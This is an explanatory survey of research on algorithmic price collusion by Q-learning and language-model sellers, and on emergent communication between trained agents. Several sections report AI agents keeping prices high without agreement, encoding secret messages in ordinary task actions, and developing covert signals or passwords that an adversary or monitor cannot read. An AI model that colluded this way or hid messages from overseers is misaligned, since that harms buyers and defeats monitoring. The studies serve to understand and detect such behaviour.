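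To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round and then let both programs continue. Where the sellers had settled on 1.78, the rival then cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.55, whether the forced cut was large or small. Even after a cut of only four cents, both sellers went down to about 1.55 in the next round, far below the forced price. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

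The programs can coordinate only through the price history. Each program receives its own profit and the last pair of prices, and because demand is fixed, the profit adds no information about the rival beyond those prices. When Calvano and colleagues removed the price history from the programs' tables, the index dropped to little more than the 0.12 that the price list alone can produce. Programs that placed little weight on the future also priced more competitively, with an index of 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35. Experiments that let agents talk cannot separate the effect of past prices from that of words as cleanly.

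Other changes to the market weakened coordination without ending it:

| Change to the main setting | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Demand varies widely at random | 0.70 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Sellers do not see past prices | slightly above 0.12 |

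The drop with three sellers partly reflects poorer learning. The table grows from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, so the same amount of exploration covers each cell less often. With more exploration, the index for three sellers rose to about 0.75. A rival that comes and goes weakened the threat of punishment more. The sellers reached an equilibrium in fewer than 10% of those sessions, and their punishments were so mild that a price cut was often profitable.

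### Sellers that take turns

Real pricing programs rarely update at the same instant. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) therefore has two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices, so each price lasts two rounds. The products are identical, and all customers buy from the cheaper seller. Each seller's Q-table has one row for each price its rival may currently be charging, and no record of earlier prices.

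A seller that sees only its rival's current price can still punish a price cut. On its turn, that price is both the one it must compete with and evidence of whether the rival has cut. Klein ran 1,000 simulations with seven possible prices. In 667 of them, the sellers ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and in 241 of these they charged the monopoly price. He then forced one seller in each of these 241 runs to cut its price. Prices fell for a few rounds and then jumped back to the monopoly level, and the seller that had cut lost money overall. Letting the sellers also see their own last price raised profits moderately but slowed learning.

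With 25 possible prices, the sellers almost never reached an equilibrium, though their average profit stayed above the benchmark. They repeatedly undercut each other step by step until one of them jumped back to a higher price. The same seller always made this increase, at its own expense, while the other profited from it. This pattern is hard to call an agreement, since one of the two could usually have done better, but customers still paid more than under competition.

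Klein concludes that making both firms update their prices simultaneously would prevent collusion in his market if they also could not see past prices. Hiding past prices alone does not prevent it, because the firms can sustain collusion using only the current price.

### High prices through failed learning

The critics accept that the programs charge high prices but explain those prices differently. In their 2023 paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin studied programs that operate batteries, which store electricity to sell later. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, although they saw only past market prices and their own payoffs. Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration could produce this result without any sophisticated strategy. They also found that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs were learning.

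Exploration can mislead a seller even if it tries every price. Klein describes simulations by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which two programs ended up testing the same prices at the same time. In the two-price market, if A and B both try the low price in the same rounds, each earns 6 from it, compared with 10 from the high price. Neither finds out that it could earn 14 by charging the low price alone. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a related effect, "spontaneous coupling", in which two programs' learning becomes linked.

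Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, studied what a pricing program learns from the prices it did not charge. An ordinary Q-learning seller updates only its estimate for the price it set, which they call asynchronous learning. A synchronous learner also calculates what the other prices would have earned and updates those estimates. Suppose seller A ignores future profits and values the high price at 10 and the low price at 7, because seller B was also charging the low price when A last tried it. If both sellers now charge the high price, an asynchronous A leaves the 7 unchanged. A synchronous A calculates that the low price would have earned 14, and with a learning rate of 0.15 its estimate rises over four rounds to 8.05, 8.94, 9.70 and 10.35. The low price is now valued above the high one, so A cuts its price.

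In simulations by Asker and colleagues, sellers that placed no weight on future profit reached competitive prices with synchronous learning, while asynchronous learning could bring prices close to the monopoly level. Threats of future punishment cannot deter such sellers, so those high prices were not collusion in the narrow sense. Building simple economic reasoning into the asynchronous programs also changed their prices significantly. A designer who wants lower prices may therefore do better by giving sellers more information about what they could have earned. In a real market, though, a firm has to estimate those missed profits from uncertain demand.

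### How often the programs learn a collusive strategy

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) reduced the market of Calvano and colleagues to two prices, the competitive and the monopoly price, so that they could list every possible strategy. A strategy specifies a price for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, so there are 16 strategies and 256 pairs. Only three symmetric pairs can be equilibria. In the first, both sellers always charge the low price. In the second, both charge the high price until one of them cuts it, and the low price from then on. In the third, called win-stay-lose-shift, each seller charges the high price if both charged the same price in the last round and the low price otherwise.

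Win-stay-lose-shift punishes a price cut with a single round of low prices. This was never enough to deter a cut in the earlier two-price example, where a cut gained as much as a round of low prices cost. Here a cut gains only 0.030 and a round of low prices costs 0.115, so without exploration a discount factor of 0.27 is enough.

Neither collusive strategy is an equilibrium while the sellers explore heavily, because a rival that mostly picks prices at random does not respond to punishment. At a discount factor of 0.95, win-stay-lose-shift becomes stable only once the share of random prices falls below 29%, and the permanent threat once it falls below 52%. The sellers must still discover the strategy. Early on, they can usually reach two high prices only if both explore the high price in the same round. The chance of this was about 2% around round 12,300, when win-stay-lose-shift first became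 possible, and less than 0.01% by round 40,000.

Of 1,000 runs, 41% ended in win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4% in the permanent threat and 3.6% in low prices throughout. In about 53%, the final strategies were not an equilibrium, although prices could still be high. When den Boer and colleagues sped up learning by making exploration fade ten times as fast, the share of runs with a collusive strategy fell from 46% to 16%. At a hundred times the original speed, it was 1%.

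They also object to using the forced price cut as a test, because non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern. One way this could happen follows from their own figures. In the market with 15 prices, the best price against a rival that picks at random is about 1.58. A seller may have learned what to charge in rarely visited situations while its rival was still exploring, and would then charge about 1.58 in any unfamiliar situation. After a forced cut, this would look like punishment. It would also explain why the sellers in the original study went to roughly 1.55 whatever the size of the cut, which Calvano and colleagues read as evidence of a deliberate penalty. In one session that they mapped in full, prices fell and then climbed back from every starting pair except the one on which the sellers had settled, even when the starting prices were higher.

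### What the defenders reply

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues respond directly to Asker and colleagues in *Algorithmic Collusion*. They argue that the two groups studied programs that explore in different ways, either at random or mechanically. A program can explore mechanically, without randomness, if its table starts with values that are far too high. Each price it tries earns less than its value in the table, so the program lowers that value and moves on to the next price. Calvano and colleagues maintain that asynchronous programs do learn genuinely collusive strategies when they explore at random.

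Their 2020 results give this reply some support. If high prices came only from a failure to learn, they should also appear when sellers have no memory or care little about the future, but in those cases the index was close to what the price list alone would produce. More exploration before prices settled also tended to raise profits, whereas a simple lack of exploration would predict the opposite. On average, the sellers also gave up only 0.2% of the profit they could have earned, and in about half of the main sessions each seller's strategy was the best response to the other's.

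*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports from earlier work that enough exploration removes collusion. That need not contradict the result above, because Calvano and colleagues let their programs explore widely and then stop, whereas constant exploration keeps disrupting any arrangement. Above the thresholds of den Boer and colleagues, constant exploration rules out the collusive equilibria in the two-price market.

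In the main setting of Calvano and colleagues, high prices depend on the price history, and a seller that cuts its price usually ends up worse off. Sellers therefore have little reason to undercut, whether the rival's response began as a learned threat or as a leftover from early exploration. This finding is narrower than the claim that the programs learn to collude, and it does not hold for Q-learning in general, since half of the simpler runs ended outside any equilibrium and sellers that give no weight to future profits can also reach high prices.

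### Newer learning methods

Later research has extended both sides of the dispute. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) replaces the table with a neural network, so that one round's experience also changes the estimates for similar situations. It tests the programs by forcing the rival's price up as well as down. The programs lowered their prices after a cut but generally did not after a rise. A seller that charged a low price in every unfamiliar situation would have lowered its price in both cases, so this result is better evidence of punishment than the original test.

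By contrast, *Learning to Charge More* proves that under ordinary Q-learning, prices can lock in above the competitive level once experimentation ends. The proof holds for any number of firms and any finite list of prices, and the paper gives a lower bound on the probability of this outcome. It classifies the lock-in as spurious because no threat keeps the price in place.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) applied the experiment to financial trading, using programs that hold private information about an asset. These programs also sustained collusive profits without communicating. Dou and colleagues attribute the result to two separate mechanisms and identify the conditions for each, so collusion may have more than one explanation even within one kind of market.

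High prices can also arise without reinforcement learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that estimate demand with an incorrect model and then charge the price that is optimal under that model. The model may, for example, omit the rival's price. If A and B happen to raise their prices together, A loses few customers, concludes that its customers are insensitive to price and raises its price again. This result involves no punishment and does not require the firms to run their programs in exact synchrony. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) likewise cites learning programs that reach high prices when their exploration is limited, even though they store too little information to represent a threat.

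The remedy for high prices in a simulation depends on their cause. If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, removing the price history should lower them, as it did for Calvano and colleagues. This would not help with sellers that already ignore their rivals' prices, which need a better model of demand or more informative feedback.

### Markets that change faster than the programs learn

In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, sellers with a middling learning rate and exploration speed took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. If each round lasts five minutes, that is about eight years. Den Boer and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem, and the later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning reaches collusion only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. At a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 100 rounds make up only about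 0.6% of the value of a steady profit. This is less damaging if the discount factor is only a program setting and doesn't reflect how the firm values future profits. With five-minute rounds, a factor of 0.95 roughly halves the value of a profit that arrives an hour later, and no firm discounts that steeply. But Klein found that his programs failed to learn when he set the factor very close to 1, so a programmer cannot simply set it to match the firm's actual patience.

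Calvano and colleagues answer that profits start to rise long before prices settle, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. They tested how well this training carries over by pairing each trained seller with a new partner. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, which suggests that each original pair had developed its own way of coordinating. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which is still long for a shop but perhaps only hours or days in a financial market. Both sellers in each new pair had trained in the same market with the same method. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the training environment to a different market.

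A further difficulty is that both sellers in the standard experiments use the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronization suggests sellers would need an explicit cartel agreement. It adds that the first alternative pricing rule tried outperformed Q-learning. Klein considers it unlikely that any firm prices its goods with Q-learning alone.

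Real sellers also have private reasons to change their prices. In the simulations, any price cut that is not exploration is a move against the other seller. If a real rival's costs fall for months and the program cannot observe this, it cannot tell a price cut that reflects lower costs from one that breaks the arrangement. Calvano and colleagues tested a market with random demand and one with a rival that entered and left, but they left lasting changes in one firm's costs or demand to future research.

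## Trained agents that signal through messages and actions

The pricing programs could watch each other but could not send messages. Between 2016 and 2022, other researchers gave untrained agents a message channel but no language, and rewarded them for solving a task together, so any meaning in the messages had to come from the training. Most of these agents had nobody to hide from, but the experiments show how a code can arise without anyone designing it, and how to check whether the agents use it.

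### How a signal acquires a meaning

Agents have difficulty establishing a new code because the sender gains nothing from a useful message unless the receiver responds correctly, and the receiver has no reason to respond until messages carry information. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways to overcome this problem. In their main experiments, neural-network agents shared one team reward and could send one bit per step.

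In the first method, an agent treats a message like any other action and learns its value by trial and error from the team reward. A sender can learn very little this way. In a small example, agents 1 and 2 each see a random digit, 0 or 1. Agent 1 sends agent 2 a one-bit message, and agent 2 then picks the number 1 or 2. The team gains 1 if the two digits and agent 2's number add up to an even total, and loses 1 otherwise. As long as agent 2 ignores the messages, it is right half the time whichever bit agent 1 sends, so both bits earn 0 on average and agent 1 has no reason to prefer either.

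The second method lets the sender learn from the receiver's errors. During training, the message can be any value between 0 and 1, and the training program calculates how a slightly higher or lower value would have changed the receiver's error. It then adjusts the sender's network to reduce that error. After training, the channel carries only zeros and ones. Foerster and colleagues found they had to add noise to the channel during training, which pushed the messages towards two well-separated values.

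The researchers tested both methods on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden brings one randomly chosen prisoner into a room with a light switch, which is the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoners win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited the room, and lose if the announcement is wrong. With three agents, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 games. From the third day on, the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had already been in the room. With four agents, trial and error did no better than no communication, unless all agents used copies of the same network.

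In a harder game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. Trial and error failed, but the method that passed errors back to the sender learned a binary code for the digits. Four bits allow 16 patterns, so there are about 29 billion ways to give each of the ten digits its own pattern, and the reward favours none of them. An outsider who sees only the bits cannot tell which code the agents use. Foerster and colleagues could work it out because they knew both the digit and the bits in 1,000 games. A designer who wants to decode messages later therefore needs to log what each agent saw as well as what it sent.

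### Why people cannot read the code

Knowing what the sender saw is less helpful when the code does not follow human categories. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, showed a sender and a receiver two photographs. Only the sender knew which was the target. It sent one symbol from a list of 10 or 100 that had no initial meaning, and the receiver picked a photograph. Both agents earned 1 if the choice was right and 0 otherwise. They shared no network and learned by trial and error from this payoff alone. After 50,000 training games, the receiver picked the right photograph in 99–100% of the test games.

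One type of sender used only two symbols, although the photographs showed 463 kinds of object. Lazaridou and colleagues interpreted the symbols as a rough division into living and non-living things, but that cannot be the whole code, because the receiver succeeded 99% of the time. If each symbol stood for a fixed half of the objects, both photographs would fall into the same half about half the time, and the receiver would have to guess, which would lower its success rate to about 75%. The symbol must therefore depend on a comparison between the two photographs, as "the larger one" does in ordinary speech. The same object can get a different symbol when it appears next to a different distractor, so a dictionary of symbols and objects would not capture the code.

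Other senders used up to 58 symbols, but the symbols also matched human categories poorly. The researchers grouped objects by the symbol that the sender used most often for them and checked how many belonged to their group's most common category, such as mammals or weapons. At best, 46% did, which was 27 percentage points above chance. *How agents see things* (2018) found that, in the same kind of game, the two agents' internal representations of the images matched each other almost perfectly but did not capture what kinds of object the images showed.

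The reward largely explains why these codes are hard to read, so an unreadable code is not evidence that the agents are hiding anything. Agents are rewarded for telling two pictures apart, and they can use any difference between them. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) shows mathematically that a code can solve such a game optimally even if the inputs that share a message have nothing meaningful in common. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman also blame the game's objective and propose games about whole sets of objects, which require more general concepts.

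Lazaridou and colleagues then alternated the game with lessons that taught the sender the ordinary names of objects. Its symbols now corresponded to English words, and the agents still succeeded every time. People shown the word and the two photographs chose the right one in 68% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Some links were easy to guess (all ten participants understood "dolphin" as a stretch of sea), but in many cases the sender used a familiar word in a way that only the trained receiver could follow.

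### Messages that predict an action but influence nobody

An unreadable message may also be meaningless. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions. Positive listening means that a message changes its receiver's behaviour compared with a blank message.

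The two-seller market can show the first without the second. Suppose demand is strong in half of all rounds and weak in the rest, and that both sellers can see which it is. Each charges the high price when demand is strong and the low price when it is weak. Seller A also sends "1" when demand is strong and "0" when it is weak, but seller B ignores the messages. A researcher can find this out by swapping A's messages before they reach B:

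| Demand | A sends | B's price in the ordinary log | B receives after the swap | Price if B ignores messages | Price if B relies on messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | High | 0 | High | Low |
| Weak | 0 | Low | 1 | Low | High |

A's message and B's price both depend on demand, so in the ordinary log the message predicts the price perfectly and appears to carry one full bit of information to B. After the swap, B's price stays the same, whereas it would change if B relied on the messages. The log alone is not enough to tell whether B relies on them.

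Lowe and colleagues found a similar illusion in trained agents. Two agents played short games with randomly drawn payoffs, which both could see, and exchanged messages before choosing an action. The researchers measured speaker consistency, the amount of information that an agent's message gives about its own next action. In games with two actions per agent, they got these results:

| Training condition | Speaker consistency |
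|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.202 |
| A random message replaces each message before it arrives | 0.198 |
| The part of the network that produces messages is not trained | 0.171 |
| Separate networks produce messages and actions | 0.028 |

The first two values are indistinguishable given the variation between runs. The messages predicted the sender's actions equally well when no message ever reached the other agent, so their usefulness cannot explain why they developed. Lowe and colleagues attribute the pattern to the network's design, in which one set of internal features produced both the action and the message, and training had organized those features around the action. In 89.3% of test games, changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice. The messages were also largely redundant, because the receiver could predict the sender's action about as well from the payoffs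 alone.

Simple correlations can also miss communication. Suppose A always announces its action truthfully, and B's best response is to match that action in half of the games and do the opposite in the other half. B uses every message, but across all games its actions show no correlation with A's announcements. A test for positive listening has to change the message while keeping the rest of the situation fixed. Cutting the channel after training is a weaker test, because a network may perform badly on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful. Later detectors for hidden signals built on this distinction.

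### Messages in the moves of an ordinary task

In the experiments described so far, sending a message carried no penalty and had no purpose except communication. Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, removed the message channel. The sender receives a secret message and then performs an unrelated task. The receiver watches the sender's actions and guesses the message. Both agents earn the task reward plus a bonus *ζ* for a correct guess.

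In the simplest version, there are two equally likely messages, and the sender takes a single action, which earns 4, 3 or 0. It can always take the best action or use different actions for the two messages:

| Sender's choice | Average task reward | Correct guesses | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the action worth 4 | 4 | 50% | 4 + *ζ*/2 |
| 4 for one message, 3 for the other | 3.5 | 100% | 3.5 + *ζ* |
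| 4 for one message, 0 for the other | 2 | 100% | 2 + *ζ* |

Sending one bit lowers the task reward by 0.5, so signalling raises the total reward only if the bonus is greater than 1. With a bonus of 4, signalling raises the total from 6 to 7.5. But agents that learn by trial and error may never start signalling, because a sender that first settles on the best action gives the receiver nothing to interpret.

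In longer tasks, agents can signal with almost no loss of reward because many sequences of actions earn the same reward. Sokota and colleagues had a sender cross a four-by-four grid in at most eight steps, which allows 20 shortest routes and others that use the two spare steps. In their method, the sender first learns to do the task well while leaving some of its choices random, and the secret message then determines those choices. Averaged over all messages, each action remains as frequent as before, so the average task reward does not fall. This method performed at or near the optimum even with 128 possible messages (seven bits). A sender that learned its signals from reward did well with 8 or 32 messages, but with 128 its receiver guessed correctly only slightly more than half the time.

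The researchers then used two computer games, each with two available actions. In Cartpole, the sender balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Pong it moves a paddle up and down. The sender used its moves to transmit a black-and-white image of 256 pixels in Cartpole and one of 484 pixels in Pong. With suitable settings, the receiver recovered every pixel and the sender still achieved the maximum score.

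Random interference affected Pong and Cartpole differently. When the game replaced 5% of the sender's moves with random ones, the image sent through Pong arrived intact, but the sender won only about 80% of its games. In Cartpole, the score stayed at its maximum, but the image had a few barely visible errors. Adding noise to agents' actions may therefore reduce their performance before it removes the signal.

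These figures measure how much information actions can carry when sender and receiver are prepared in advance. Sokota and colleagues gave both agents the same procedure and the same model of the sender's ordinary behaviour, so the agents did not discover the code themselves. A monitor that expected a player without deliberate randomness might notice the variation in the sender's actions, although one that compared them with the partly random model would see the usual frequencies.

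### Signalling in front of an adversary

*Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games* (Yu, Mu and Goodman, 2022) adds an adversary to a picture-naming game. A speaker had to describe a target so that its partner could identify it, without revealing it to the adversary. The pair developed covert signals when they had more training time than the adversary or shared knowledge that it lacked. Training against the adversary also left the pair with fewer messages, each with more possible meanings.

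Ambiguous messages help if the listener can resolve them and the adversary cannot. Suppose a message could refer to any of four objects, and the listener always knows which one is meant because of shared knowledge. An adversary that knows only the four possible meanings would be right 25% of the time. An adversary with the listener's training and knowledge could interpret the message as well as the listener does, so the result of Yu and colleagues depends on the adversary's disadvantage. Monitors in larger simulations may be at a similar disadvantage, because they usually join after the agents have learned to work together, or read the messages without seeing what the agents see.

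Agents can also use signals to find out who is on their side. In *Emergent Password Signalling in the Game of Werewolf*, Lipinski et al. (2022) trained agents to play a party game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. Using a vocabulary of one word, the agents developed passwords that let them tell which players were werewolves.

### What language models changed

Agents built on language models can signal to each other without first training together over thousands of games. They start with a shared language, and their training texts have given them similar expectations about which words or choices stand out. One agent can propose a plan in its first message and the other can understand it at once, as the sellers in the metals market could. Later experiments examine what language models can convey through ordinary numbers and wording without joint training.

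Even when agents communicate in a human language, people may not be able to follow them. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses reference games, with models that process both images and text. The models often understood the resulting protocols better than people did.

The older experiments provide little evidence of how often such codes will appear in larger systems. Their agents had a fixed partner, a narrow task and a reward that depended directly on being understood, and in the hardest games the training program also passed the receiver's errors back to the sender. Some of these conditions return if a developer trains several language-model agents together on a joint reward. Words could then drift from their usual meanings, as "dolphin" did, while the messages still looked like English. The intervention test of Lowe and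 colleagues is easier to apply to larger systems than the older results are, because a researcher can replace a message and watch the receiver's next action without knowing what the message means.

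## Language-model sellers with and without messages

Training on large amounts of text gives a language model a working knowledge of prices, rivals and price wars, so it does not need the hundreds of thousands of practice rounds that Q-learning sellers went through. In 2024, Fish and colleagues provided the first evidence that language-model sellers also keep prices high without exchanging messages. Later experiments mixed models from different developers or let the sellers exchange messages.

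### Two prompts in the same market

Fish and colleagues placed two GPT-4 sellers in the market Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Fish and colleagues gave the sellers all recent prices but not the demand formula, and did not tell them that the rival was a program. They instructed each seller to seek the highest possible long-run profit, without suggesting cooperation or retaliation.

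The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the main goal and warned against actions that undermine it. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The version that stressed profit led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to a monopolist's. With the other version, the average price was 1.69, and the average profit corresponded to a profit-gain index of 0.55. The extra information about low prices does not explain the gap, because sellers with the profit-focused prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price sells more.

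Two bidders competing for an item they valued equally were just as sensitive to the prompt's wording. On average, each earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction when the prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when it pointed out that higher bids win more often.

Telling the sellers to value early profits more did not have the effect that theory predicts for impatient sellers. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the sellers mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often as before. A prompt instruction about patience is therefore a poor substitute for the discount factor in a Q-learning program, which the program uses directly in every calculation.

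The result also held when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a different model, GPT-5.2, and the profit-focused prompt. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit gives an index of 0.43.

### Do the sellers punish price cuts?

The sellers wrote down their plans in every round, so the researchers could search them for threats. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the seller choose its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. In both tests the researchers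 also erased the seller's other notes, but this alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

A seller may worry about a price war without starting one when a rival cuts its price. Fish and colleagues also estimated how much each seller's price followed its rival's previous price. With the profit-focused prompt, when a rival's price was ten cents lower, a seller's price in the next round was about one cent lower. Because sellers also tended to stay near their own last price, a lasting cut of ten cents would eventually lower the rival's price by about two cents. In this market, a seller that made such a cut from the monopoly price would still earn about 10% more than before, so a response this weak would not deter the cut.

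*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) applies to language-model sellers the familiar objection that high prices alone cannot show how sellers would react to a price cut. Fish and colleagues estimated reactions from the price changes that happened to occur, so their estimates might understate the reaction to a sudden large cut. Testing this requires forcing a seller to cut its price, as in the Q-learning experiments. For now, the high prices meet the broad definition of algorithmic collusion that Fish and colleagues use, but the evidence that they meet the narrower definition is limited.

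### Mixing models from four developers

Competing firms may buy pricing tools built on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated this with four sellers, using the cheapest available versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, each with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. The sellers could not communicate. They saw the last 20 rounds and their own short notes, and were prompted to seek long-run profit. Lee tested eleven mixes of models, running each mix 20 times for 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

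The figures below cover the last 50 rounds. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of them.

| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
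| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The profit-gain index can be misleading on its own. The GPT markets' negative score does not mean that the sellers competed. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing. Similarly, in four of the Gemini runs, the sellers all opened at 3.00 and stayed there, although each earned less than half the competitive profit.

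Opening prices explain much of the difference between the models. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude always at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models rarely changed them. In the early rounds, they responded to about half of new undercuts with a price cut in the next round. Later, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Their high prices therefore seem to have lasted mainly because the sellers stopped adjusting, so they are weak evidence of a threat to punish undercutting.

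Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that chance could explain. The index was higher for Gemini with Claude than for either model alone, so high prices do not depend on sellers sharing a model, unlike in the theory of Cao and Hu. Markets with one seller of each model had an index well below the single-model average, but Lee cautions that none of the seven differences between mixed and single-model markets remains significant in the main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference for Gemini with GPT changed sign between the first ten runs and the last ten.

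### Who earns the gain in mixed markets

In each market with two models, Lee compared what their sellers earned, using the distance between competitive and monopoly profit as the unit:

| Pair | Higher earner | Average lead | Runs ahead, tied and behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | Claude | 0.07 | 6, 14, 0 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 0.28 | 14, 5, 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 0.12 | 10, 7, 3 |
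| Gemini and GPT | Gemini | 0.35 | 15, 1, 4 |
| Claude and GPT | Claude | 0.57 | 18, 1, 1 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 0.74 | 14, 1, 5 |

Gemini did the most to raise prices but gained less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with them. In its markets with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. DeepSeek's lower price drew customers, and Gemini rarely cut its own price in response. Economists call this price leadership, in which one firm supports a high price and the others profit by charging slightly less. The ranking was less clear when all four models competed, because Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

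Fish and colleagues found the same division of gains with a single model. When a seller with the profit-focused prompt met one whose prompt mentioned undercutting, the profit-focused seller charged more but earned less. An investigator who blamed the seller that profited most would therefore often miss the one that raised the price.

### Dividing the market instead of fixing a price

Sellers of several goods can also avoid competition by leaving different goods to each other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this. According to Lee, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents ran two firms that chose how much of two goods to produce, and each firm could make a different one more cheaply. The firms exchanged no messages, but each withdrew from the good that the other made at lower cost.

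Two firms can earn more if each makes only the good it produces more cheaply. Suppose each of two goods sells at a price of 100 minus the total quantity of that good. Firm A makes the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, while firm B has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses its most profitable quantities given the other's, the cheaper producer of each good makes 23.3 units, the other makes 13.3, and the price is 63.3. Each firm earns 722 in total. If each makes only its cheaper good, it produces 30 units, charges 70 and earns 900.

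The sign of market division is that a firm stays out of a market it could profitably enter. In the example, firm B could sell 10 units of the first good at a price of 60 and earn an extra 100 if firm A did not respond. Specialization alone is not evidence of collusion, because even under competition the lower-cost producer of each good makes 64% of it.

*Institutional AI* (2026) emphasizes that the firms had persistent memory, so they could see where the rival had limited its quantities and respond over several rounds. This makes the quantities a communication channel.

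### The same auction with and without messages

None of the sellers in these experiments had a message channel, so the experiments don't show what one adds. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in a simulated metals auction, running ten sessions with a message channel for the sellers and ten without it. GPT-4.1 controlled all the agents. The five sellers each valued one lot of metal at $80, and the five buyers each valued one at $100. Every agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, at the midpoint between a matching bid and asking price.

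With messages, the sellers asked for more than $90 on average and their asking prices moved closer together over time. Without messages, asking prices no longer exceeded $90 after the first ten rounds. Trade prices differed less, averaging $90.52 with messages (95% confidence interval $88.06 to $92.87) and $87.71 without ($86.18 to $89.69), and the intervals overlap.

The researchers treat $90 as the competitive price because it is midway between the two valuations. But in standard theory, any price from $80 to $100 balances supply and demand with five such sellers and five such buyers, so $90 is a convention and does not mark where collusion begins. The difference in prices between sessions with and without the channel is better evidence of collusion than their distance from $90.

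Coordination did not raise the sellers' profits. They earned $451 in total with messages and $613 without, although the second figure varied widely between sessions. Dividing these profits by the average margin gives roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. By the same estimate, the buyers' total gain was about $410 with messages and $980 without. The main harm therefore came from lost trades, because sellers held out for prices that buyers refused to pay.

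To measure collusion directly, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's reflections, plans and notes and score them from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (high coordination). Scores were higher when the sellers could send messages. GPT-4.1-mini did not see the messages, so that the score would reflect only the sellers' reasoning, but the sellers' notes sometimes described the messages, so the score was not independent of them. One seller, for example, wrote that messages among the sellers had confirmed a united front.

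Agrawal and colleagues had the evaluator score 500 rounds ten times each. Its scores were consistent, reaching 0.95 on a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The scores could still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same misreading ten times.

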